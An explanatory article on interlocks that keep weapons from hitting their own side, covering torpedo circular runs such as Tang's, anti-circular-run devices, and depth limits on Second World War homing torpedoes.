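# Interlocks that keep autonomous weapons from attacking their own side, and what they imply for AI agents

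## What is a weapon interlock, and how can a weapon attack its own side?

An interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous action until a set condition holds, whatever the rest of the system commands. Factories, railways and kitchens use interlocks, and so do weapons, partly because a torpedo, gun or missile battery that steers, aims or picks targets for itself can hit its own side. Attacks on one's own or allied forces, called friendly fire, are more common than armies long assumed. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributed 24 percent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to friendly fire. Military writers had usually quoted 2 percent for earlier wars, but the study's reading of old casualty surveys suggested that 15 to 20 percent may be normal.

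A microwave oven's door has a simple interlock. Opening the door trips a switch that cuts power to the part that makes the microwaves, and no button on the control panel can restore it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Microwave ovens*, the US rule, requires at least two working interlocks per oven. At least one must be out of reach of fingers and of any straight object that can be inserted 10 centimetres. No single broken part may disable them all, and if a required interlock stops working, a monitor must shut the oven down until someone repairs it.

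Adding a second switch doesn't necessarily make an oven twice as safe, because one fault can defeat several safeguards at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The FDA, which regulates these ovens in the US, described an incident in which a bare connector came loose, touched the terminal next to it and became welded there. This bypassed every interlock, and the oven ran with its door open. After the manufacturer had examined more than 2,500 unsold ovens, the FDA judged the case a one-off.

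The federal rule also requires a label warning people not to run the oven with an object caught in the door. The label addresses the same danger as the switch but works only if somebody reads and obeys it, which is the practical difference between a warning and an interlock. ISO (2024), the international standards body, defines an interlock for factory machines as a device meant to prevent hazardous functions from operating under specified conditions. A procedure has the same weakness as a warning, because anyone who forgets it can still take the dangerous action. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the US military's standard for managing hazards, ranks safeguards accordingly. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by redesign to reduce it, engineered devices, warning devices and, last, signs, procedures, training and protective gear. Under that standard, no amount of training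 or warning allows a programme to record a hazard as eliminated.

Human approval is harder to classify. A launch key is an interlock in the narrow sense, because the firing circuit stays open until someone turns the key. But the key does not ensure that the person is right to fire. If an officer turns it because a screen shows an enemy who is not there, the missile launches even though the interlock worked as designed.

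### Three routes to harm

A weapon can hurt its own side through a control fault, an identity fault, or its operators' trust in a wrong display.

In a control fault, the weapon goes or points somewhere nobody intended. The US submarine *Tang* sank in 1944 after one of its own torpedoes made a circular run, failing to straighten its course and turning back towards the submarine. A control fault also occurs when a gun following a target across the sky sweeps over its own ship's mast. In both cases, the crew may have chosen the right target.

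In an identity fault, the weapon goes where its crew or computer aimed it, but the target is a friend. *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (Frank, 2026) lists recent losses that look like identity faults. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, and Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after an encounter involving another US aircraft. That loss is harder to classify because officials did not explain how the mistake happened or disclose whether anyone had fired.

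Soldiers relied on wrong information about targets before they had computer screens. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's study, describes artillery crews who fire where a forward observer radios that the enemy is, with no way to confirm the report. When shells went astray in the Second World War, the cause was often that the observer had misreported his own location, even though he had correctly described where the target was relative to him and the gun crews had done their job.

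An air-defence crew looking at symbols on a screen is in much the same position as those gunners. Adding a person to watch the screen helps less than one might expect, for a reason that the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives about monitors in general. A check usually needs access to the very information it is checking, Leveson (2006), in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, points out, and the same false assumption can sit in both the monitor and the thing monitored. If a computer mislabels a friendly aircraft and the operator sees only the label, the operator is not an independent safeguard. (This route often begins with an identity fault inside the machine, so the two overlap. They call for different repairs, though: better identification for one, and for the other a second source of information that does not pass through the same computer.)

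According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, very few friendly-fire incidents result from mechanical malfunction alone, and almost all come from deliberate but mistaken human decisions. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces Army figures on 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, which attribute 45 percent to poor coordination, 26 percent to misidentified targets and 19 percent to inexperience, with the rest unknown. These shares may not apply to weapons that steer themselves, since a rifle bullet cannot turn back toward the shooter. But they suggest that even a very good device against control faults would not prevent most friendly fire.

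The famous cases also differ from one another, though they are often cited together. *Tang*'s torpedo hit the submarine that had fired it. Patriot, a US surface-to-air missile system, shot down one British and one American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a foreign airliner with no part in any fighting. Only the torpedo turned back on the vessel that fired it, and a device that stopped torpedoes from doing so would not have protected the airliner's passengers.

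Official vocabulary blurs this a little further. In December 2026, the Pentagon replaced "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", which its spokesman, Sean Parnell, quoted by Frank, defined as "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units". The new term fits the Patriot shootdowns reasonably well. It fits *Tang* poorly, because the crew had targeted an enemy ship, and the definition doesn't cover the airliner.

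### Physical conditions and identity judgements

An interlock is only as good as the condition it depends on, and for weapons those conditions fall into two very different groups.

A physical condition is something measured directly about the weapon itself, such as the distance it has run, its heading, its depth or where its barrel points. Direct measurement matters to weapon designers. A fuze is the part that sets off a warhead, and the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, an earlier edition of the US safety standard for fuzes, defines a fuze's "environment" as a specific physical condition to which it may be exposed. The *Fuze Safety Design Quiz* from NDIA, an American defence-industry association, describes a proposed design in which the missile's guidance processor signals to the fuze that an accelerometer has registered ten times the force of gravity for eight seconds after the launch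 signal. The quiz rules this out as a condition for arming, the change that makes a warhead able to explode. One of the explanations it offers the reader to choose from is that the fuze does not sense the acceleration itself. A fault in the relay can make the measurement wrong even if the missile and the accelerometer are both working.

An identity judgement is an inference from signals, behaviour or context about who or what the target is. This evidence can mislead even when every instrument works. *Avoiding Fratricide* notes that Syria and France fought on the American side in the Gulf War, but Syria used the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France. American armoured personnel carriers that had lost their way were mistaken for Iraqi ones because they were cutting across the general direction of advance. Factors unrelated to the target can also affect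 the judgement. In training exercises, an air-defence unit that had just been attacked was much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile.

Identifying a craft electronically still requires inference. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems send a coded radio signal to which friendly craft reply automatically. A reply from a reliable system is good evidence that a craft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because neutral aircraft and friendly craft with broken transponders also fail to reply.

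The practical difference is where the information comes from. A gyroscope on board a torpedo can measure its heading without any information about the enemy. Determining whether a distant aircraft is friendly requires information about that aircraft, which may be off course, badly equipped or disguised. Physical conditions can still fail as safeguards, because instruments such as gyroscopes break and because each condition protects only against the danger it tracks. For example, a missile's warhead cannot explode until the missile has travelled a set arming distance. This ensures that the missile is safely clear of its launcher, but it may still be heading for an ally.

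### Two opposite errors

A weapon can fail by acting when it must not or by not acting when it must. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states that a bomb must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never otherwise. *Always/Never*, a Sandia National Laboratories documentary about the engineers who worked on the problem, is named after these two requirements. Each extra lock makes an accident less likely, but it is also one more part that can jam when the weapon is needed.

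The conflict is sharper for identity judgements, because the evidence is uncertain and somebody has to decide how much is enough. *Avoiding Fratricide* compares how different forces have settled this. US Navy fighters defending an aircraft carrier during hostilities treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show that it is friendly or at least not a threat, since a single attacker that gets through can do enormous damage. Fighters defending a wide area assume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly, because another layer of defence is behind them. Tank crews follow a rule closer to the carrier's, because the tank that shoots first has a large advantage and the crew's own lives are at stake.

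A little arithmetic makes the comparison exact. Let p be the probability that an unknown aircraft is hostile, F the cost of shooting down a friend and M the cost of letting an enemy through. Shooting costs (1 − p) × F on average, and holding fire costs p × M. Shooting is therefore the cheaper choice once

p > F / (F + M).

If losing the carrier would be 99 times as bad as shooting down a friend, the threshold is 1 percent, and crews should fire on almost anything they cannot identify. If missing an intruder is only a ninth as bad as shooting down a friend, the threshold is 90 percent. These numbers are invented, and no crew calculates this way under attack, but the rules of engagement above follow the same logic. With the same evidence, moving the threshold in either direction reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

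This is why stricter safeguards can lead to more deaths. The Office of Technology Assessment drew total casualties as a U-shaped curve. As precautions tighten, losses to friendly fire fall, but past some point losses to the enemy rise faster than friendly-fire losses fall. The curve is a sketch without numbers, and real examples are hard to confirm. Some people alleged that overly strict identification rules in the Gulf War let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down a US jet. The Pentagon was unsure at the time but thought a surface-to-air missile was the more likely cause.

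Better information can reduce both errors at once. *Avoiding Fratricide* cites a computer simulation of land combat in which friendly fire disappeared when the forces had either perfect knowledge of the tactical situation or perfect identification. Real forces have neither, and how well they judge also depends on how much danger they are in. In US tank exercises, mistakes became less frequent at shorter ranges, where targets are easier to recognise. At very short range the rate was very high again, because tanks only get that close in a chaotic melee.

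Interlocks triggered by physical conditions largely avoid this problem. A torpedo heading back at its own submarine is hardly ever on its way to an enemy, so stopping it sacrifices almost no chance of hitting one. The remaining drawback is that a faulty safety device can turn a good torpedo into a dud.

### Fail-safe design and its limits

A system is fail-safe if a fault leaves it in its harmless state. Leveson's examples include the air brakes on heavy vehicles, where air pressure holds the brakes off. If the line breaks, the pressure drops and the brakes come on. Similarly, the arm on old railway signals went to "stop" if its cable snapped. Leveson calls these passive safeguards, because they rely on physical principles and work without having to detect the fault. Active safeguards must detect a problem and then correct it, which gives them more ways to fail. However, passive safeguards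 restrict the designer more and are not always feasible.

Leveson also notes that a system can be moved to a safe state only if one exists. A train's safe state is standing still. For a weapon, the obvious candidate is being unarmed or not firing, which works well for a single torpedo. If the steering fails and the warhead stays inert, the submarine loses only one shot.

A ship's air defences, by contrast, have no setting that is safe for everyone. If a fault shuts them down during a missile attack, they can't hit friendly aircraft, but they can't protect the crew either. Firing at anything unidentified would protect the ship but endanger friendly forces. Calling such a system fail-safe therefore means little without specifying who is safe from what. Designers can reduce the problem by shortening the time a weapon spends in its dangerous state, for instance by arming a missile only when it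 is near its target. They can also make recovery from a shutdown quick. According to Leveson, people are less likely to bypass a system's protection on purpose when it is easy to get the system running again.

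## Why did torpedoes circle back, and what stopped them?

Most torpedoes in the Second World War could not sense their targets. The crew calculated a course to meet the enemy ship, and the torpedo only had to hold that course for one or a few minutes. To stay clear of the vessel that fired it, the torpedo relied mainly on a gyroscope, a spinning wheel whose axle keeps pointing in one direction, and on the mechanism that connected the wheel to the rudder.

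### How a gyroscope holds a torpedo on course

The U.S. Navy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, Vol. 1* (1957) explains how the Mark 15 destroyer torpedo steers and notes that all the non-homing types used much the same mechanism. Before firing, a pin locks the gyroscope's wheel with its axle along the length of the torpedo. At launch, compressed air spins the wheel to full speed in just over half a second, and the pin snaps out. The wheel sits in pivoted rings called gimbals, so the torpedo can roll, pitch and turn around it while the axle keeps pointing the way the torpedo pointed at launch.

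A small rod then detects any difference between the torpedo's heading and the axle's. The propeller shaft drives the rod back and forth throughout the run. Two prongs at the rod's lower end pass on either side of a cam that marks the set course, without touching it while the torpedo is on course. If the torpedo swings to one side, a prong strikes the cam and twists the rod. On its return stroke, the twisted rod moves the valve of the steering engine, an air-driven piston that throws the rudder over to bring the torpedo back. The torpedo overshoots slightly, the other prong strikes the cam, and the rudder goes the other way, so the torpedo follows a very shallow weave.

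Submarines often had to fire at ships that were not straight ahead of their tubes. Before firing, the crew rotated the plate carrying the rod and cam, so that the torpedo left the tube already "off course" by the chosen angle. The torpedo ran straight for a short distance, turned to the new heading, and then ran straight again (Amusing Planet, 2019).

The piston in the steering engine moves all the way in one direction or the other, whereas the piston that controls depth can hold its rudders at any position in between. In a working torpedo, the hard turns to left and right cancel out. If the steering rudder jams, it is likely to jam all the way to one side, which makes the torpedo run in a circle. This is close to the opposite of a fail-safe design, because a fault can easily leave the torpedo turning in only one direction.

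A gyro fault can produce the same circle with a perfectly good rudder. If the pin fails to release the wheel, the axle turns with the torpedo, and the rod registers no change of heading however far the torpedo swings. On a straight shot the rudder would then stay wherever it last went. On an angled shot the torpedo would go on turning towards a heading that it could never reach. (These cases follow from how the mechanism works. Which of them happened on a given occasion is usually impossible to establish, because the torpedo sank or blew up.)

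### *Tang*, *Tullibee* and *Trinidad*

On the night of 24 October 1944, the submarine *Tang* was in the Formosa Strait, preparing to sink a crippled Japanese transport with the last two of its 24 torpedoes, both electric Mark 18s. According to the Navy's damage report, transcribed on ibiblio as *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, the crew first withdrew to 10,000 yards from the escorts and spent about an hour checking the torpedoes. They drew them partly out of their tubes, aired the batteries, inspected the gyros and confirmed that the steering gear moved freely. *Tang* then returned at six knots to a range of about 900 yards. Her captain, Richard O'Kane, pointed the submarine at the aiming point so that neither torpedo would need to turn.

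The first torpedo ran straight. The last one swung left as soon as it was out of the tube, broke the surface and kept turning. The men on the bridge could follow its phosphorescent wake through half a circle. O'Kane called for emergency speed and tried to swing the submarine clear, but according to the damage report, this only moved the point of impact farther aft. About 20 seconds after firing, 570 pounds of explosive went off against the port side near the stern. Nine men survived and 78 died.

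The timing is approximate, because O'Kane wrote the account from memory about a year later, after leaving a Japanese prison camp. Another survivor, Clayton Decker, quoted by Amusing Planet, had heard from men on the bridge that the torpedo went some 300 yards before it jumped out of the water and veered. At a Mark 18's speed, travelling 300 yards out and 300 back would take about 37 seconds. The damage report's version is more detailed and fits the geometry better, but in either version the warhead had ample time to arm.

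Nobody knows what went wrong inside the torpedo, and the damage report names no defect. The usual explanation for circular runs is that a torpedo starts its planned turn and never straightens, but this shot had no planned turn. Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* attributes circular runs and similar malfunctions mostly to poor preparation or faulty adjustment by crews. That may be right for many of them, but *Tang* doesn't fit that explanation well. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS 306)* records that 22 of the 24 torpedoes from this patrol hit enemy ships, and the one that came back was one of the two the crew had just spent an hour on.

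*Tullibee*, another American submarine, had sunk north of Palau seven months earlier, on 26 March 1944, leaving a single survivor. The evidence is thinner in her case, and the ibiblio report says only that there is evidence her own torpedo circled back. Cox (2017), writing as the Navy's director of history in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, states the circular run as a fact but lists the torpedo type as unknown.

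Surface ships could also torpedo themselves. On 29 March 1942 the British cruiser HMS *Trinidad*, escorting the Arctic convoy PQ 13, fired at a damaged German destroyer, and one of her torpedoes turned round and hit her, killing 32 men. The usual explanation is that extreme cold affected the torpedo's gyro or thickened its oil. If so, the gyro failed, not the rudder, and that distinction matters for the device the US Navy later adopted.

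### How often did it happen?

Amusing Planet reports "at least thirty documented cases" of circular runs by American submarine torpedoes during the war. The figure circulates widely, but no sound source for it has come to light. The article cites none, and neither the *Tang* damage report nor Cox gives a total. The article also dates *Tullibee*'s sinking to 29 July 1944, the day the Navy struck her from its register, so its details need checking. Thirty may be about right, but if the number comes from patrol reports, it is a minimum, because a submarine that sank with all hands filed no report.

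*Culpable Negligence*, an American Heritage memoir by a former officer of the submarine *Trigger*, is much more alarming. It says that nearly every submarine had at least one circular run, and that three of *Trigger*'s own torpedoes came back while the author was aboard. The Council of American Ambassadors describes such malfunctions as infrequent, but both accounts can be true. *Tang* fired 24 torpedoes on one patrol, so one circular run in a submarine's whole career would still be rare per shot.

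The memoir also tries to estimate how many unexplained losses were really circular runs. Of 42 American submarines sunk on patrol, seven left survivors who could say what had happened, and two of those seven were *Tang* and *Tullibee*. Another 20 vanished without any cause that can be matched to a Japanese attack. If the same share applied to them, the number would be

2/7 × 20 ≈ 5.7,

or as many as six more submarines. Adding the 15 losses that investigators could match to known events gives 2/22 × 20 ≈ 1.8, or about two.

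Neither sum deserves much weight. When a submarine on the surface is hit by its own torpedo, men on the bridge may be thrown clear, but a crew under depth charges usually cannot escape, so circular runs are probably over-represented among the seven. The second sum probably underestimates circular runs, because most of the 15 matches were likely to Japanese attacks, and such a match rules out a circular run. The author concedes that the truth will never be known.

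The memoir also helps explain why the fault went unrepaired for so long. In October 1942 *Trigger* was submerged, with her keel at 100 feet, when one of her torpedoes returned and exploded violently nearby. The memoir attributes her survival to a second defect that partly cancelled the first. The torpedo carried a magnetic exploder, meant to go off directly beneath a ship's keel, but these exploders tended to go off before the torpedo was close enough to do serious damage.

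The Navy then repaired one of them. It ordered the magnetic exploders switched off in June 1943, according to Cox, found that the contact exploders behind them were also defective, and had fixes in place by early 1944. It never completely cured the circling of the Mark 14, its standard submarine torpedo. A torpedo that came back in 1944 was therefore more likely to explode against the hull than one that came back in 1942, and both of the American submarines known to have sunk themselves were lost in 1944. (Cox knows of none sunk by a circling Mark 14, although *Tullibee*'s might have been one.)

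### Why the arming distance did not save *Tang*

*Tang*'s torpedo did have an interlock against exploding near its own submarine. Water flowing past the moving torpedo turned a small propeller, the impeller, which drove a train of gears. The warhead could not explode until the gears had turned far enough. The U.S. Navy textbook shows how this works in a related exploder, the Mark 6. The detonator starts inside a steel-walled "safety chamber", where it could go off without setting off the main charge. The impeller slowly screws the detonator upwards into the booster, a small charge that sets off the main one. It also turns a wheel that keeps the firing circuit disabled until the wheel has turned far enough.

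The damage report on ibiblio gives the figures for *Tang*'s Mark 18: about 29 knots, and arming after roughly 200 yards. A knot is about 2,025 yards an hour, so

speed = 29 × 2,025 / 3,600 ≈ 16.3 yards per second

time to arm = 200 / 16.3 ≈ 12 seconds

distance run in 20 seconds = 16.3 × 20 ≈ 326 yards.

The torpedo had been armed for about eight seconds when it struck. Nothing suggests that the arming gear malfunctioned. It measured distance travelled through the water, and the torpedo had travelled more than 200 yards. The textbook describes the exploder as arming when the torpedo "reaches a safe distance from the firing ship", but that is true only if the torpedo keeps moving away from the ship.

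For a torpedo that makes a full circle back to a fixed launching point, the distance run is the circumference, π times the diameter d. The warhead is still safe on its return only if

πd < 200 yards, so d < 64 yards.

A torpedo that runs any wider circle is armed when it comes back. *Tang* was moving while the torpedo ran. At six knots she would have covered about 68 yards in 20 seconds, and somewhat more with the burst of emergency speed. But she was 104 yards long and the torpedo hit her near the stern, so it probably struck close to where her bow had been at the moment of firing. The run was therefore roughly a full circle, about 104 yards across.

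A longer arming distance can protect a submarine from its own circling torpedo, but it can also lose hits on the enemy. To cover *Tang*'s circle, the arming distance would have had to exceed 326 yards, and to cover a circle 200 yards across, it would have had to exceed 628. Earlier the same night, *Tang* had fired at a tanker and a transport from between 600 and 700 yards. At the longer setting, the closest of those shots might have been duds. The distance a torpedo has run is a physical condition that is easy to measure and hard to fake, but it is only a stand-in for the torpedo's distance from the submarine.

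### Measuring the turn instead

The torpedo's gyro already provided a better condition. It registers turns, and a torpedo heading back to its launcher has turned roughly half a circle.

According to American Heritage, destroyer torpedoes had a device of this kind during the war, but submarine torpedoes did not. The memoir reports O'Kane's guess that someone may have thought a submarine under depth-charge attack would want to fire a torpedo set to circle and hit the ship overhead. Nobody ever did this, since submarines under attack went deep, where a torpedo would have flooded and sunk. If O'Kane's guess is right, designers left out a safeguard to preserve a tactic that was never usable. A footnote in the *Tang* damage report mentions that the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons office, was by then developing an anti-circular-run device.

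Homing torpedoes made such a device more urgent, because they steer towards sound and could home on the submarine that fired them. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* says the major new safety requirement was to avoid the launching vessel and other friendly ships. Designers met it with depth limits, a straight run to the target area before homing began, and anti-circular-run devices.

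One of the first American torpedoes designed after the war was the Mark 35, which General Electric built for the Navy. James Shannon, an engineer on the company's torpedo programme, recalls in a history published by NavWeaps that the specification included an anti-circular feature because torpedoes had occasionally turned back during the war "with disastrous results". Shannon also recalls that a different safety device required crews to set two switches by hand when loading, one to make the torpedo ready and one to allow the battery to start. Destroyer crews kept overlooking the second switch, so their torpedoes did not run. After the designers removed it, reported "material failures" fell sharply. The Navy bought few Mark 35s, but the programme's lessons went into the Mark 37.

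Naval Ordnance Systems Command's *MIL-G-19027D(OS)*, the purchase specification for the Mark 37 torpedo's steering gyro, describes how its anti-circular-run device worked. The gyro contained electrical contacts that closed and shut the torpedo off if it turned between 165 and 175 degrees from its firing course in either direction. The passage on the contacts does not mention disarming the warhead.

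The choice of angle looks odd at first, since it lets the torpedo complete almost half a circle. But on a circle of diameter d, a torpedo that has turned through an angle θ is

d × sin(θ/2)

from where it started. At 170 degrees that comes to 0.996d, so the cut-off acts when the torpedo is almost as far away as the circle will ever take it. *Tang*'s last torpedo, on a circle 104 yards across, would have reached 170 degrees after about 154 yards and nine and a half seconds. It would have lost power roughly 100 yards from its launching point and before its warhead had armed. It would have glided on a little way, and *Tang* was moving, so this does not prove that she would have escaped, but her chances would have been far better.

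One of the device's two limits, both visible in the specification, was that it worked only until the Mark 37 began to search for a target. An electrical signal then withdrew the contacts so that the torpedo could manoeuvre freely. This was unavoidable, because a homing torpedo may need to turn right round to chase a submarine, so a half-turn during the search is no longer evidence of a fault. The designers at least made the circuit require 26 volts to withdraw the contacts, which was the safer arrangement because losing power would not by itself have removed the protection.

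The other limit was a common-cause failure: the contacts were inside the same gyro that steered the torpedo, so one fault could disable both the steering and the cut-off. If the rudder jammed, the gyro still detected the turn and the cut-off worked. If the gyro stuck and swung round with the torpedo, the steering would go wrong and the contacts would stay open, so the cut-off would fail. The *Trigger* memoir describes a jammed rudder, so the device probably dealt with the more common fault. It might not have helped *Trinidad*, if cold really did disable her torpedo's gyro.

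### The loss of *Scorpion*

The Mark 37's cut-off also figures in the most disputed case of a submarine possibly sunk by its own weapon. The American nuclear submarine USS *Scorpion* was carrying Mark 37s when it sank southwest of the Azores in May 1968, killing all 99 men aboard. A Navy court of inquiry could not establish the cause with certainty, but treated an accident with one of its torpedoes as a leading possibility.

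John Craven, a Navy scientist whose analysis helped find the wreck, became the best-known advocate of this theory. He concluded from underwater recordings of the sinking that *Scorpion* was heading east, although Virginia, her home, lay to the west. A torpedo starting up inside its tube would explain a sudden reversal of course. A running torpedo's gyro registers the submarine's turn as the torpedo's own, so the crew could turn the submarine around to close the anti-circular-run contacts and shut the torpedo off. In one version of the theory, the turn failed to stop the torpedo, the crew ejected it, and it homed on *Scorpion*. In another, the warhead exploded on board.

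The evidence against the torpedo theory comes from the wreck and from a closer study of the sounds. In 1969 the Navy torpedoed an old submarine, *Sterlet*, and its analysts compared the recording with *Scorpion*'s. They concluded in 1970 that the first sound from *Scorpion* had not come from a large explosion inside or outside the hull. Photographs and dives showed a largely intact torpedo room and no clear sign of a torpedo hit. Other investigators have proposed a hydrogen explosion from the main battery, or flooding that the crew could not control. No explanation has won general acceptance.

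The physical evidence seems stronger than an inference from the submarine's heading, so the torpedo theory is probably wrong, though nobody has ruled it out. Even if it is right, *Scorpion*'s torpedo failed differently from *Tang*'s. A Mark 37 that had left the tube and begun to search would already have withdrawn its contacts. Its steering would have been working, but it would have homed on the wrong submarine, and no measurement of its own turning could have caught that identity fault.

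### From contacts to software

The Mark 48, which replaced the Mark 37 as the US Navy's main submarine torpedo, entered service in 1972 and has gone through many versions. *MK 48 In-Service Support Equipment*, a NAVSEA brochure from about 2007, calls the then-current version "software-driven". An inertial measurement unit, which tracks rotation and acceleration, has replaced the older gyro and feeds data to the torpedo's computer. The brochure does not describe a circular-run cut-off or give an angle that would trigger one, so the public can't directly compare any such cut-off with the Mark 37's contacts.

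The brochure gives more detail about the warhead. The exploder stays locked until a switch closes in response to the torpedo's speed. It then needs signals that the torpedo has reached the point where it may attack and has acquired a target, followed by a coded command to fire. According to the brochure, this chain has "no single point of failure". The speed switch depends on a physical condition, much like the old impeller. The later signals come from the torpedo's own electronics, which determine its position and detect targets, so one error there could satisfy several conditions at once. NAVSEA also says the warhead system has had no safety incidents since 1982. That is reassuring about premature explosions, but the claim comes from a sales brochure and covers only the warhead, and a torpedo can turn back without exploding.

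The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, assessed a version of the Mk 48's software in its fiscal year 2023 report, *Mk 48 Torpedo Modifications*. The version simplified the instructions a crew gives the torpedo before launch, which now included "more intuitive safety features that protect ownship from the torpedo", ownship being the submarine that fires it. The office judged the new version effective and an improvement for operators. The report's wording implies that part of the protection depends on settings that people choose and could in principle get wrong. Clarity on the screen therefore affects safety, which was never the case with the Mark 37's contacts.

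The same assessment found that the torpedo's reliability had fallen below the Navy's requirement. A year later, the fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *Mk 48 Torpedo Modifications* reported that the torpedoes fired in the 2023 tests had met reliability needs. In both years, DOT&E rated the torpedo "not survivable" to cyberattack and kept the details classified. Neither edition discloses whether an attacker could reach the settings that protect the submarine. The Mark 37's contacts could stick or lose their gyro, but they could not be altered through software.

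## How were homing torpedoes kept off friendly ships?

A homing torpedo is designed to leave its set course and turn towards whatever noise it detects. Most of that noise is cavitation, the sound of bubbles forming and collapsing around a turning propeller, and friendly propellers make it too. According to *A Brief History of US Navy Torpedo Development*, the acoustic weapons of the Second World War attacked the source of a sound "indiscriminately".

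Tom Pelick, a torpedo engineer, recounts in the journal of the Naval Submarine League that an early American prototype turned towards a distant fishing boat as soon as it was fired in a test. The engineers lost the torpedo, and a fisherman found it on the seabed after the war, with its homing system still working after three years.

### The Mark 24's ceiling

That prototype became the Mark 24, code-named Fido, which Allied aircraft began dropping on German submarines in May 1943. It carried four hydrophones, or underwater microphones, around its middle: left, right, top and bottom. The torpedo's own body blocked sound from the far side, the Naval Submarine League explains, so a ship to the right produced a stronger signal in the right-hand hydrophone. A circuit subtracted one signal from the other and moved the rudder until a voltage from the rudder's own position cancelled the difference.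 In effect,

rudder angle to the right = k × (right signal − left signal),

where k is a constant set by the circuit. When both sides were equally loud, the rudder centred and the torpedo ran straight at the source. A second circuit did the same for up and down.

This formula does not distinguish a German submarine from a British destroyer. Even comparing loudness was difficult with 1942 electronics. Engineers found it so hard to match two amplifiers that early systems used only one and switched it back and forth between left and right. Recognising a particular ship by its sound would have been far harder.

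Instead, the designers limited the depths at which the torpedo could home. The up-and-down circuit also received signals from a pressure gauge, which measured depth, and a pendulum, which measured tilt. After the drop, these two held the torpedo at a fixed depth until the hydrophones picked up a strong enough sound. Homing then took over, but if the torpedo came within about 40 feet of the surface, the gauge and pendulum regained control. The torpedo could still home toward a ship, but it was supposed to level off underneath.

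Depth is a physical condition, and an easy one to measure. Seawater adds about 0.44 pounds per square inch of pressure for every foot of depth, so the ceiling corresponded to

40 × 0.44 ≈ 18 pounds per square inch

above the pressure at the surface. A noisy ship could confuse the hydrophones, but its noise did not change the water pressure. The ceiling worked as a substitute for identification because the ships the Allies wanted to protect were on the surface and the submarines they wanted to sink were usually below it. It did nothing for a friendly submarine travelling at depth.

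The interlock also kept the Mark 24 torpedo from attacking enemy submarines on the surface, and in the spring of 1943 some of them stayed up to fight. On 11 May, according to the Royal Navy Research Archive's *A History of HMS BITER*, one exchanged fire with a Swordfish, a British carrier biplane, for five minutes before diving. A Mark 24 would have been useless against it until it dived. But aircraft had depth charges and guns for surfaced submarines, and air attack tended to drive submarines under, where the torpedo could reach them, so the interlock was probably only a modest handicap.

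The combat record supports this. *A Brief History of US Navy Torpedo Development* counts 204 Mark 24 attacks on submarines, which sank 37 and damaged 18. The torpedo therefore sank a submarine in 18 percent of attacks, compared with 9.5 percent for depth charges dropped from aircraft. American crews sank 31 submarines in 142 attacks, or 22 percent, which leaves 6 in 62, or about 10 percent, for the other Allies. The history attributes the difference to the Americans' better opportunity for training. If that is right, the torpedo was much better than a depth charge only when well-trained crews used it.

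### How Fido bit HMS *Biter*

As well as relying on the ceiling, Allied aircraft generally did not drop homing torpedoes while working with surface ships that were hunting submarines, according to the Naval Submarine League. An aircraft and a destroyer chasing the same submarine therefore could not freely use their best weapons at the same time, but they could take turns. On 13 May 1943, for example, a British Liberator bomber damaged the submarine U-456 with a Mark 24 and forced it to the surface, and the destroyer HMS *Opportune* then left its group to attack the submarine.

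A rule about dropping torpedoes could not prevent accidents in which nobody dropped one. In November 1943 the escort carrier HMS *Biter* took Mark 24 torpedoes aboard in Newfoundland, and within ten days two of them had hit Allied ships. The Royal Navy Research Archive describes both cases. On 10 November a Swordfish carrying one lost its engine at 1,000 feet and ditched close to a convoy. The torpedo tore loose, homed on the Norwegian tanker *Gylfe* and exploded against her hull. The tanker had to return to Newfoundland with an escort.

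Six days later, another Swordfish was trying to land on *Biter* in a heavy swell with its torpedo still attached. The carrier's stern pitched up, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea just behind her. The torpedo broke free and homed on her propeller. The Naval Submarine League says only that a torpedo "chased" the carrier, and quotes the joke that followed, "Biter bitten by Fido". But the torpedo exploded at her rudder. At sea her steering seemed only slightly affected, so the crew did not realise how bad the damage was until they reached the Clyde. As *Biter* moved slowly through the anchorage towards the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, her captain ordered a turn to starboard and nothing happened. Reversed engines and a push from the tugs prevented a collision. A diver then found that nearly two-thirds of the rudder was missing. (Some accounts blame the wreckage of the aircraft for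 the damage, but the archive's account is much more detailed.)

Nobody seems to have established why the ceiling failed to prevent either hit. The crashes may have damaged the depth control. The swell may also have contributed in *Biter*'s case. She drew about 26 feet, so her keel was normally only 14 feet above the ceiling, and her stern could have dropped much of that distance as she pitched. Both warheads exploded although no airman had chosen to release the torpedoes, and the depth limit that worked after a normal drop did not necessarily work after a crash.

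### The Mark 27's floor

A submarine firing at a ship above it needed the opposite limit. The Mark 27, nicknamed Cutie, was a Mark 24 with wooden rails to fit a submarine's torpedo tube and a floor switch in place of the ceiling switch. It could attack ships on the surface but would not home below a set depth, where the submarine that fired it was supposed to be. It left the tube under its own power in 8 to 10 seconds, which avoided the noise of an ordinary launch.

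The floor protected a submarine only if it was deep enough. R. C. Gillette describes in the journal of the Naval Submarine League how USS *Sea Owl* first tried the torpedo in the Yellow Sea in November 1944. The captain took the submarine down to 150 feet, where the torpedo could not home on it, and crippled a small patrol craft with a single shot.

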